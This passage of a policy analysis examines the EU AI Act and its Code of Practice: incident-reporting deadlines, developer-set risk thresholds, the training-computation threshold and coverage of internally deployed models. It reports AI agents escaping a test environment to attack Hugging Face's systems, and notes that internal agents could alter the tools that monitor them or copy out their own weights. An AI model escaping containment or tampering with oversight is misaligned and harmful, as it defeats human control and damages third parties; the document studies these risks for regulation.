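| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights | Within 5 days |
| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
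| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

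The deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is especially useful because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not explicitly include them. However, the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definition priority, so a developer could argue that it has no duty to report a theft of model weights that has not yet harmed anyone. Near misses have no deadline of their own, but a near miss can require the developer to update its Model Report, so the AI Office may still learn of it later.

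Under Commitment 10, the developer must keep its technical documentation for at least ten years after release, and its incident records for at least five. It must also publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that sees no such need could publish none. Papadatos overstates this duty by describing publication as an unconditional requirement.

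### An example from notification to release

Suppose a company called Alder is training its first model with systemic risk, Heron, and plans to release it after six months. It could base its framework on the template that METR (2025) drew up, mainly from the Code's Safety and Security chapter, with example text and sections for the company to fill in. If Alder uses all the time it has for each step, the schedule looks like this:

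| Week | What Alder does | What the AI Office receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Learns that Heron will pass the computing threshold | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Notifies the Commission | The notification |
| 6 | Approves its safety framework | The full framework, within five business days |
| 7–20 | Trains Heron and runs quick tests | Nothing, unless there is a serious incident or the framework changes |
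| 21–25 | Carries out the full assessment, with external evaluators | Nothing |
| 26 | Releases Heron | The Model Report |
| 52 | Updates the Model Report | The new version, within five business days of approval |

The framework is due within four weeks of notification, and no later than two weeks before release. The table shows what Alder has to send without being asked, but the Commission can request more information at other times.

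In week 22, testers give Heron a copy of a small company's computer network and tell it to break in. Alder's framework places a model in the next risk tier for cyber offence once it succeeds in 25% of attempts. Heron succeeds in two of 20, or 10%. That is below the threshold, but a model with a true success rate of 25% would still succeed two or fewer times in about 9% of such tests by chance. The testers may also have given Heron poor tools, which would lower its success rate.

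Alder has to allow for such errors with a safety margin. Suppose it has decided to treat any result of 10% or more as reaching the tier. It therefore restricts Heron's hacking abilities to vetted security companies, installs a filter for everyone else and asks outsiders to attack the filter. After the filter withstands their attacks, Alder repeats the assessment, finds the risk acceptable and releases the model.

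The AI Office may first learn of the week 22 result in week 26, when customers can already use Heron. If the Office considers Alder to be acting in good faith, Alder may send an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the release but doesn't have to include all the test results.

Measure 7.7 requires developers to send the Office a model-specific report by the time of release. ALLAI mentions this duty, but later in the same document it goes too far in claiming that the Code requires no such reporting before deployment. A developer can still send the report on release day, and the chapter sets no waiting period for the Office to read it first. To prevent a dangerous release, the Office therefore has to rely on the framework, its own questions or a warning from somebody else.

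### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

Alder chose the 25% line itself. Measure 4.1 lets each developer define its own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, and Measure 4.2 then forbids the developer from proceeding if the risk is unacceptable by those criteria. Suppose a rival, Birch, sets its line at 50% and its model succeeds in 30% of attempts. Birch could release the model without adding safeguards that Alder would have to add before releasing the same model, and both would be following their own frameworks.

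The chapter does limit this freedom. For the four specified risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. A developer therefore always has to plan for a more dangerous model than the one it has. It must also justify how its criteria ensure that the risk is acceptable. The tiers have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The AI Office could tell Birch that a 50% line fails this standard, but neither the Act nor the Code contains a number it could cite.

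The developer also chooses the size of the safety margin. The chapter requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty: the risk may grow after the assessment, the tests may have missed something, and the safeguards may fail. Alder's margin was 15 percentage points. With a margin of five points, it would have acted only on results of 20% or more, and Heron would have gone on sale without the filter.

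Some developers may also judge their risks by what their competitors do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for making the amount of remaining risk it accepts depend on other companies' risks. If every developer does this, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Such a clause has some justification, because one more dangerous model may add little danger if anyone can already use an equally dangerous one without safeguards. The chapter does not expressly forbid the clause, but a developer might find it hard to explain how a rival's carelessness makes its own model's risk acceptable.

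### Exemptions

The chapter reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score higher on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also see no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. If the model qualifies for a given risk, the developer doesn't need external evaluations for that risk and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates either.

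This saves testers from repeating weeks of work on a smaller version of a model they already know. ALLAI objects that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and where. The condition about new ways to cause harm partly addresses this objection, but the developer decides whether that condition is met.

The choice of reference model is a bigger weakness. Any model on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference, even if it never went through the Code's process, provided the developer knows it well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model can also serve once the developer has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has the report. Small increases could therefore add up. If each new model scored 3% higher than its reference and then became the next reference, the tenth new model would score 34% higher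 than the original. The appendix does not expressly require developers to compare new models with the original. A careful developer would notice the trend, and the AI Office should look for it.

The second exception to external evaluation applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the situation in its Model Report. The exception is reasonable in a field with few experts, because a shortage of testers could otherwise block releases. But a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny could make the work unattractive or judge applicants too strictly. To detect this, the AI Office would need to know who applied and why the developer turned them down.

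Finally, a model is exempt from the whole security commitment if anyone can download a more capable model, because a thief has little to gain from stealing a model when a better one is free. But the Code does not specify how to compare two models with different strengths. A model could be worse than a free one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, and its theft would then matter a great deal.

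The exemption also covers protections that have little to do with theft, such as checks for tampering with the training data. Someone could plant a hidden fault in a model that millions of people use, even if a better one is freely available. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the developer must still provide adequate cybersecurity for the model, but the chapter no longer specifies what that requires.

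### Is the flexibility justified?

The drafters had to write rules for a science that is still young. One of the chapter's opening principles calls the search for effective safety methods an "evolving challenge" and welcomes more efficient methods that work at least as well. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary on the second draft, makes a related argument for co-regulation, in which companies work out the details under public supervision. It favors this approach because companies can take the specific context into account.

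The limits of current tests give some support to the drafters. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which presents a public index of model performance on the four specified risks, notes that existing safety benchmarks often cover only a small part of real use. It therefore also runs the tests with altered wording and in more realistic tasks where the model acts as an agent. If the law had fixed a passing score on one of the original benchmarks, developers could have met it without showing much about how their models behave in practice.

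Papadatos accepts that common thresholds would be more consistent but thinks they are still hard to define for every risk. He contrasts AI with aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can work towards such a figure because they have long records of how parts fail and can test them repeatedly. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics. Papadatos still wants future rules to set explicit limits.

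Critics mainly object that developers assess themselves. A 2025 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, observes that developers judge risks by their "own pre-determined acceptance criteria". ALLAI argues that commercial companies should not decide how much danger the public must accept, and that the Code largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. It wants developers to show what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite its risks.

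ALLAI also holds that no systemic risk is ever acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out every model whose risk is above zero, which probably means all the most capable ones. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks, and they can't do that without a limit that defines when they have done enough, though someone other than the developer could set it. An engineer can estimate that a model raises the yearly chance of a deadly attack by one in 10,000, but whether people should bear that risk in return for better software is a political question that can't be resolved by better testing.

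The chapter also gives developers more freedom than the immaturity of the science justifies. It requires external evaluation of models, with the exceptions above, but lets developers assess for themselves whether they have followed their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the effectiveness of such frameworks remains uncertain and that no standardised external audits of them exist. The lack of agreement on the best test is a good reason not to prescribe one, but it doesn't justify going without outside checks, because auditors could already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results.

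The AI Office can narrow this freedom without a new law, if it has enough skilled staff. It receives every signatory's framework, so it would see that Birch's line for cyberattacks is twice as high as Alder's and could ask Birch why. It could also publish guidance on how large a safety margin should be. The European Commission has said that the Office will review the Code at least every two years. At each review, the Office could turn the limits that careful developers already set into a minimum for all signatories.

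## Does the computing threshold catch the right models?

The duties of Article 55, and the Safety and Security chapter that spells them out, apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model usually falls in this class because its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Lawmakers used training computation as a proxy for danger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable and a developer can estimate it before the model exists.

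Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and they can miss abilities that the testers fail to bring out. The amount of computation is hard to dispute because it depends on how many chips ran for how long, which can be checked against records such as cloud bills. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept that computation is an imperfect proxy for capability but call it the most suitable approach at present. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

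### Estimating training computation

The guidelines allow developers to use either of two methods. The first starts from the design of the model. For a typical large language model, the usual estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the computation, *P* is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

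A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token. With 400 billion parameters, training takes 2.4 trillion operations per token, and the model reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Many developers now build models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. A model that activates 49 billion needs 294 billion operations per token, so it reaches the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens, about eight times as many.

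The second method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. A developer running 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each at half its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days. If an hour on one chip costs $2, the run would cost about $11 million, which many companies could afford.

An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may actually have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still have estimated in good faith.

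The guidelines also list what a developer has to include:

| Counts | Does not count |
| --- | --- |
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns |

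### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much computation a model's training will use before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it's below, they have to keep counting, because later training could take the model over the threshold.

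Article 51 presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. Article 52 lets the developer rebut this when it notifies the Commission. For example, it might submit forecasts that the model will score well below the leading ones on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It can't rebut the presumption by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to comply with Article 55, not as a reason to be exempt from it. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

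The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The model must match the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. The criteria for judging this are in Annex XIII of the Act and include size, benchmark results and number of users. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

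Designation is the Act's main way to cover dangerous models trained with little computation. But developers of models below the threshold don't have to notify anyone, so the Commission or the panel has to find these models. The Commission also can't designate a model that isn't general-purpose.

### Companies that modify a model

Many companies train somebody else's model further. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes the developer of the modified model if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original used, and the original carries systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the cutoff takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk.

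According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger those duties. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that the original developer can't foresee how such extensive retraining would change the risks, which implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes.

Some small changes matter a great deal, though. Someone with access to a model's weights can use a tiny fraction of the original computation to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The one-third rule also leaves a gap for models just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the second company has added less than a third of the original computation. The Commission could still hold the second company responsible,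 because the one-third figure is only indicative and the test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

A company can also make a model more dangerous without training it further, for instance by connecting it to hacking tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) argues that unclear definitions make it hard to say whether such a change affects the model or only the system around it. It proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture. The hacking tools would then belong to the system, and the one-third rule would not apply to them.

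### Does the threshold catch too many models?

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about five to 15 developers. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the chapter, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

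Current counts are lower, and not very reliable. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reports that the research institute Epoch AI counted 12 "notable" models above the threshold in April 2026. The same site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives more than 30 a month later. Both counts are second-hand, and the site itself labels its source for the second as weak. They probably include different kinds of models, since more than 18 new ones in a month would be surprising. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

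A count of models doesn't show how many developers the rules reach. Six developers could have five models each, for a total of 30, and still fit the drafters' assumption. The Commission also treats everything a developer derives from one large initial training run as one model, which reduces the number of separate assessments.

The Commission's own letters are a better sign of overreach. In late August 2026, it asked more than 30 companies for information about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. That is more than twice the drafters' upper figure. But the Commission did not name the companies, and receiving a letter doesn't prove that a company has a model with systemic risk.

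A threshold that catches too many models raises costs, especially for smaller firms, and can weaken supervision. If most of the safety frameworks and Model Reports sent to the AI Office cover models well behind the frontier, its specialists have less time for the few models that could be very dangerous.

### Which dangerous models does it miss?

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A scientist can enter part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This could help develop vaccines, but it might also help someone design a pathogen. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. ESM3's developer offers the larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, only through an online service with safety filters.

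Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate models like ESM3 at present. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it wouldn't normally qualify. Even if it did, its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, so the Commission would have to designate it as a model with systemic risk.

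The Act is less clear than the guidelines. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues therefore think the Commission could already interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3. They would combine this with revising the guidelines. They also propose letting the Commission designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose, which would require amending the Act, and using other EU laws, such as export controls.

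Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, but that figure probably belongs to the largest. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. If the Commission dropped only the language condition from the guidelines, they would cover the largest version, which is behind safety filters. The smallest version, which anybody can run without those filters, would probably still fall below the 10^23 threshold.

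The case of ESM3 is stronger evidence of a gap in the law than of an imminent threat, because it is still uncertain how dangerous the model is. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They did not test this in experiments, and they cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

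The threshold can also miss **distilled models**, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The guidelines don't count the computation used to train the larger model. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. A dense model with 400 billion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, which took about 8 × 10^23 operations. The total counted is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold, even if another company used 10^26 operations to train the larger model. If the start-up published the synthetic data, it could leave out the 8 × 10^23 operations as well.

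The gap is smaller when a company distils its own model, because the Commission counts the small version as part of the large one's lifecycle. A distilled model usually performs worse than the original, but it may still be capable enough to do harm, and the start-up may not have copied the original's safeguards.

The threshold also does not count the computation used when people run a model. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a network. If the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, without more training. A model can also do better on a single attempt if it has more time to reason. The Code tells signatories to consider the computing resources available during use when they assess risk, but this helps only if the model is already in the strictest class.

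### Should the threshold go up or down?

Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that describes both errors: many models probably exceed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less computation. Better training methods make both errors worse. If the computation needed for the same result halved each year, developers could match a 10^25-operation model after three years with 1.25 × 10^24 operations. The threshold would have to fall to keep catching models with the abilities that originally worried lawmakers, but it has to rise to catch only the most advanced models, because the leading developers keep using more computation.

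The Act favours raising the threshold, because its standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. A model could leave the strictest class because its competitors have improved, even though it is as useful to a terrorist as before. This makes some sense if equally dangerous models are already available to everyone, but less if the leading models have strong safeguards and the one that falls behind has none.

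Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove many weaker models from the strictest class, but also more efficient ones that may be dangerous. The example model with 49 billion active parameters would then need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. For safety, it would be better to keep a low threshold as a trigger for notification, decide quickly on rebuttals, and use capability tests to find dangerous models above and below it. The drafters of the Code wanted a higher threshold to be considered, along with a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, criteria based on capability, and a statement that the Commission would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Such a statement would share the weakness of the Act's moving standard.

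The Commission can update the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51, in the copy published by the compliance company Prighter, uses the words "shall adopt", so the Commission must update the threshold when necessary. But it largely decides when that is.

The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold for more than a year. In July 2025, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would present member states with a plan for updating it that September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their companies, and Bengio supported a revision along with a way to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its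 priorities for the year but had lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. This puts adjusting the number ahead of developing the capability criteria that could correct its mistakes. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The Omnibus did not change the threshold either. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has defended the Act's ability to keep up and pointed to advice from the Scientific Panel. As of late October 2026, the threshold remained at 10^25, with no public sign of a delegated act to change it.

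## Do the rules cover models that have not been released?

The computing threshold can put a model in the strictest class while its developer is still training it. The developer's duties are less clear before it sells the model, or if it never does. Companies usually use new models themselves before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

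### How an unreleased model can do harm

A model can be stolen before it is released, because its weights exist as soon as training has produced them. An early copy may be more useful to a criminal than the finished product, because developers add many safeguards late in development. If a developer decides that a model is too good at hacking to sell but keeps using it, thieves have a strong reason to steal it and plenty of time to try.

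Staff may also give internal models more freedom than the models customers use. According to Pistillo, an AI system that automates research may need access to computing power, the company's code, and information about the company's security and oversight. If people lose control of such a system, it can do more damage than a customer's chatbot, for instance by changing the tools staff use to monitor it.

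Companies also use their models to build better ones. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has made training those models more efficient. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pistillo summarises the main worries, which are that capabilities could grow explosively and that people could lose the ability to understand, audit or control the resulting models. A hidden fault in one model could also pass to the next. If a regulator first examines a model on release day, several generations of internal models may already have shaped it.

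### Which provisions apply?

The answer depends on two legal terms. A developer *places a model on the market* when it first supplies the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. A developer *puts a system into service* when it supplies the system for first use, which expressly includes the developer's own use in the EU. The Act applies the second term to AI systems but not to general-purpose models.

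| Text | What it means for an unreleased model |
| --- | --- |
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, putting them into service is enough. |
| Article 2(6) | The Act does not apply to systems or models that a developer builds and puts into service only for scientific research and development. |
| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before market placement or service. |
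| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in use for research, development or prototyping before market placement. |
| Recital 97 | A model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. |

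The Commission's guidelines follow the recital. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, their examples of placing a model on the market include a company using it internally for work that is essential to serving its customers or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, and that the duties apply from then on.

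If Article 2(8) excludes development, it seems to conflict with duties that apply from the first day of training. For a model intended for release, there are two ways to reconcile the texts. On a narrow reading, the developer must be able to show at release that it dealt with the risks of development, but it breaks no law if the model does damage during training. On a broad reading, the duties bind the developer during training, and the Commission could demand better safeguards then.

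The duty to notify the Commission supports the broad reading. It can arise before the main training run starts, which would be odd if the Act didn't cover models at that stage. Article 55 also covers risks that come from a model's development. Signatories of the Code have gone further by agreeing, in Measure 4.2, to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable. But a defender of the narrow reading can answer that the notification duty only helps the AI Office prepare for a release, and that a voluntary code can't extend a law's scope.

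A model that its developer never intends to sell is the harder case, because there may be no release that requires the developer to account for the model.

### The argument that internal use is covered

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house. Pistillo works through the legal texts in detail. He calls the question open, but his most persuasive route to covering such models has four steps:

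1. A company that makes an AI system available to its own staff puts the system into service.
2. Companies use their internal models as parts of such systems.
3. A general-purpose model inside such a system counts as placed on the market.
4. The exclusions for research and testing do not cover this use.

The definition of putting into service supports the first step, since it mentions the developer's own use. But that use must take place "in the Union", and most leading developers are based in the United States. Pistillo answers that a company's engineers in Europe may use the system. He adds that Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it, so an American system that produces research results for a European office could be covered. Even so, a company could avoid the Act by keeping both the system and its output away from European staff, and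 this might be easiest for the most dangerous internal uses.

The second step is less open to dispute. A model can't write code or run experiments without other software around it, and the combination is an AI system. The exceptions are models that researchers examine without connecting them to anything, which are also less able to cause harm.

The third step is the most vulnerable because it rests on recital 97, and a recital can help courts interpret an article but can't override it. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting systems into service, but not models, and a court could conclude that lawmakers left models out on purpose. The recital also exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential for a product. A developer might say that its research agent qualifies because no customer ever uses it. The Commission could reply that the agent is essential for a product if it writes much of the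 code for the next model the company sells. That argument would be weaker if the agent only tried out ideas that the company later dropped.

Pistillo also considers an argument that doesn't depend on the recital. EU law on deforestation treats a company's use of goods in its own business as commercial activity, so using a model in one's own business might count as supplying it on the market. He admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between the two legal terms. It is also far from the ordinary meaning of "market".

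The fourth step concerns the exclusions. The one in Article 2(8) covers only activity before a system goes into service. If internal use counts as service, the exclusion ends when that use begins, which may be hard to pinpoint in practice. Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic deployed several versions of the model internally for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and more staff began using it over time. The model was doing useful work while it was still being tested and changed.

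Article 2(6) has no time limit, but it exempts a model only if scientific research is its sole purpose. The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, so Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to distinguish the two. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include scaling up production in a factory. By analogy, he would exempt a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not a system that finds ways to use the company's chips more efficiently.

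The comparison with chemicals makes sense, since a small, contained experiment can do less harm. But a project's size is an unreliable sign of its purpose. Pistillo himself points to the Large Hadron Collider, which is enormous but wasn't built to develop a product. The EU's data protection law also supports his case less well, because it counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. And a discovery from a purely scientific project may be used in a model released a year later.

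The Act's purpose is also an argument for covering unreleased models. If the Act covered weaker models inside internal systems but left out the general-purpose ones, the most capable AI would be subject to the fewest rules. This is a good reason to resolve an ambiguity in favour of coverage, but it doesn't justify adding words that the lawmakers left out. They could have covered internal use explicitly, as California did in SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

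The imaginary company Alder shows how much depends on the details. Suppose it trains a second model, Finch, above the computing threshold and never sells it:

| What Alder does with Finch | Probable position |
| --- | --- |
| Tests it before anybody uses it for work | Outside the Act under Article 2(8), unless Finch is on its way to market and the broad reading is right |
| Uses it to answer customers' questions in the EU | Covered, because the process is essential for a service to others |
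| Lets engineers in Dublin use it to build the next product | Probably covered, but only if the courts accept recital 97 |
| Lets only engineers in California use it for the same work | Doubtful, unless people in the EU use the output |
| Studies it in a closed laboratory and uses it for nothing else | Probably outside under Article 2(6), if Alder also built it only for that |

Pistillo concludes by calling the coverage of internal systems a "clear-cut rule", but his analysis better supports his earlier remark that the question remains open. The case for coverage is strong when a company uses a model for everyday work in Europe and weak when it keeps the model in a laboratory abroad. Only the Court of Justice can settle the cases in between.

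Even if the Act covers Finch, the Code's reporting system is poorly suited to it. A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report when it places a model on the market. If Alder accepts that internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the report is due when that use begins. If Alder doesn't accept this, the Office may learn about Finch only indirectly, through the report on Alder's next product. That report must describe how the product has been used to develop other models, and which other AI Alder plans to use to improve it over the following six months. A careful reader might find Finch there, but Alder could have been using Finch for a year by then.

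### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models got out of the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web called it the first documented case of an autonomous agent leaving its test environment to attack another company's production systems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) and other early coverage described an agent powered by two OpenAI models. In a later technical report, which Andrš quotes, OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

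On the narrow reading, Article 2(8) excluded OpenAI's testing of that model because OpenAI had not placed it on the market, so Article 55 did not require OpenAI to contain it. If another model in the attack was already on the market, OpenAI had the usual duties for that one. It would be strange for the law to cover one model in an attack but not the one with the larger role.

Even on the broad reading, whether the rules cover the research model depends on what OpenAI had used it for before the test. If staff in Europe were already using it for ordinary work, it was in service, and the later test could not count as activity "prior to" service. OpenAI would then have had a duty to assess and mitigate the risk that the model might escape. If OpenAI had only experimented with it, the argument for coverage would have to be that the model was part of developing a product. Labeling it a "research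 model" does not rule this out, because research on a future product is still product-oriented.

The victim, Hugging Face, is an American company, but European developers use its platform, and a systemic risk under the Act only has to affect the EU market. It is harder to show that the Act covered the model at all.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but this is weak evidence that the law required it to, since a company may inform a regulator out of prudence or because the victim has already gone public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A less cooperative developer could read Article 2(8) as exempting an attack by a model that it never meant to sell, and not report it.

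It is also uncertain how much a clear duty would have helped. OpenAI already had commercial and legal reasons to keep its models out of other companies' computers, and its containment still failed. A duty under Article 55 would have helped if it had led OpenAI to have outsiders attack the test environment first, or to keep such a capable model off a weakly isolated network, but a required risk assessment that nobody checked would probably have changed nothing.

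### The dispute over "legislative gaps"

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, have responded to such incidents by warning of "legislative gaps". They argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected", according to an October report in The New Indian Express.

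The Commission says the rules can apply before a model is released. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the news agency AFP that the law can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase", if the provider experiences a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. He counted cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse among such cases. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab48.

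The two sides are partly talking about different things. The members of Parliament stay close to the wording of Article 2(8), but they go too far if they mean that the law ignores development altogether, because a developer that sells a model has to deal with the risks that arose while building it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, similarly told AFP that developers must have addressed safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, but that the recent incidents happened during testing.

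Regnier's answer is reassuring about cases where a developer has already lost control of a model and the effects have reached the EU, but it does not show that the developer had to prevent this. If the Commission can act only after harm has spread outside the company, the rule works more by punishing harm than by requiring precautions. He also doesn't say which article gives the Commission this power over a model that no one has placed on the market. A spokesman's view doesn't bind the courts, and a developer facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it there.

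The Commission could make its position much clearer without new legislation by revising its guidelines to explain when internal use begins, which duties apply before then, and whether building a commercial model counts as an essential process. This would help developers that want to comply, but it would do little against a developer willing to go to court, because guidelines can't widen the Act's scope.

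An amendment would be safer. Lawmakers could add the internal use of models with systemic risk to Article 2(1)(a) and require developers to notify the AI Office when that use begins. They could keep the exemption for small scientific projects by applying the new duty only above the computing threshold. Some research would still slow down, and developers could move more of it out of Europe unless the rule also covered models they later sell there. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers are already calling for stronger oversight of internal models and that the Commission is looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's findings may show whether the existing text is enough.

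### Who pays for the damage?

The members of Parliament also say the gap is worse because the EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It dealt with claims under national law for damage caused by someone's fault. The claimant normally has to prove the fault, the damage and the causal link between them. With AI, the defendant usually has the relevant documents, and even an expert may struggle to explain why a system did what it did. The proposal offered claimants two kinds of help.

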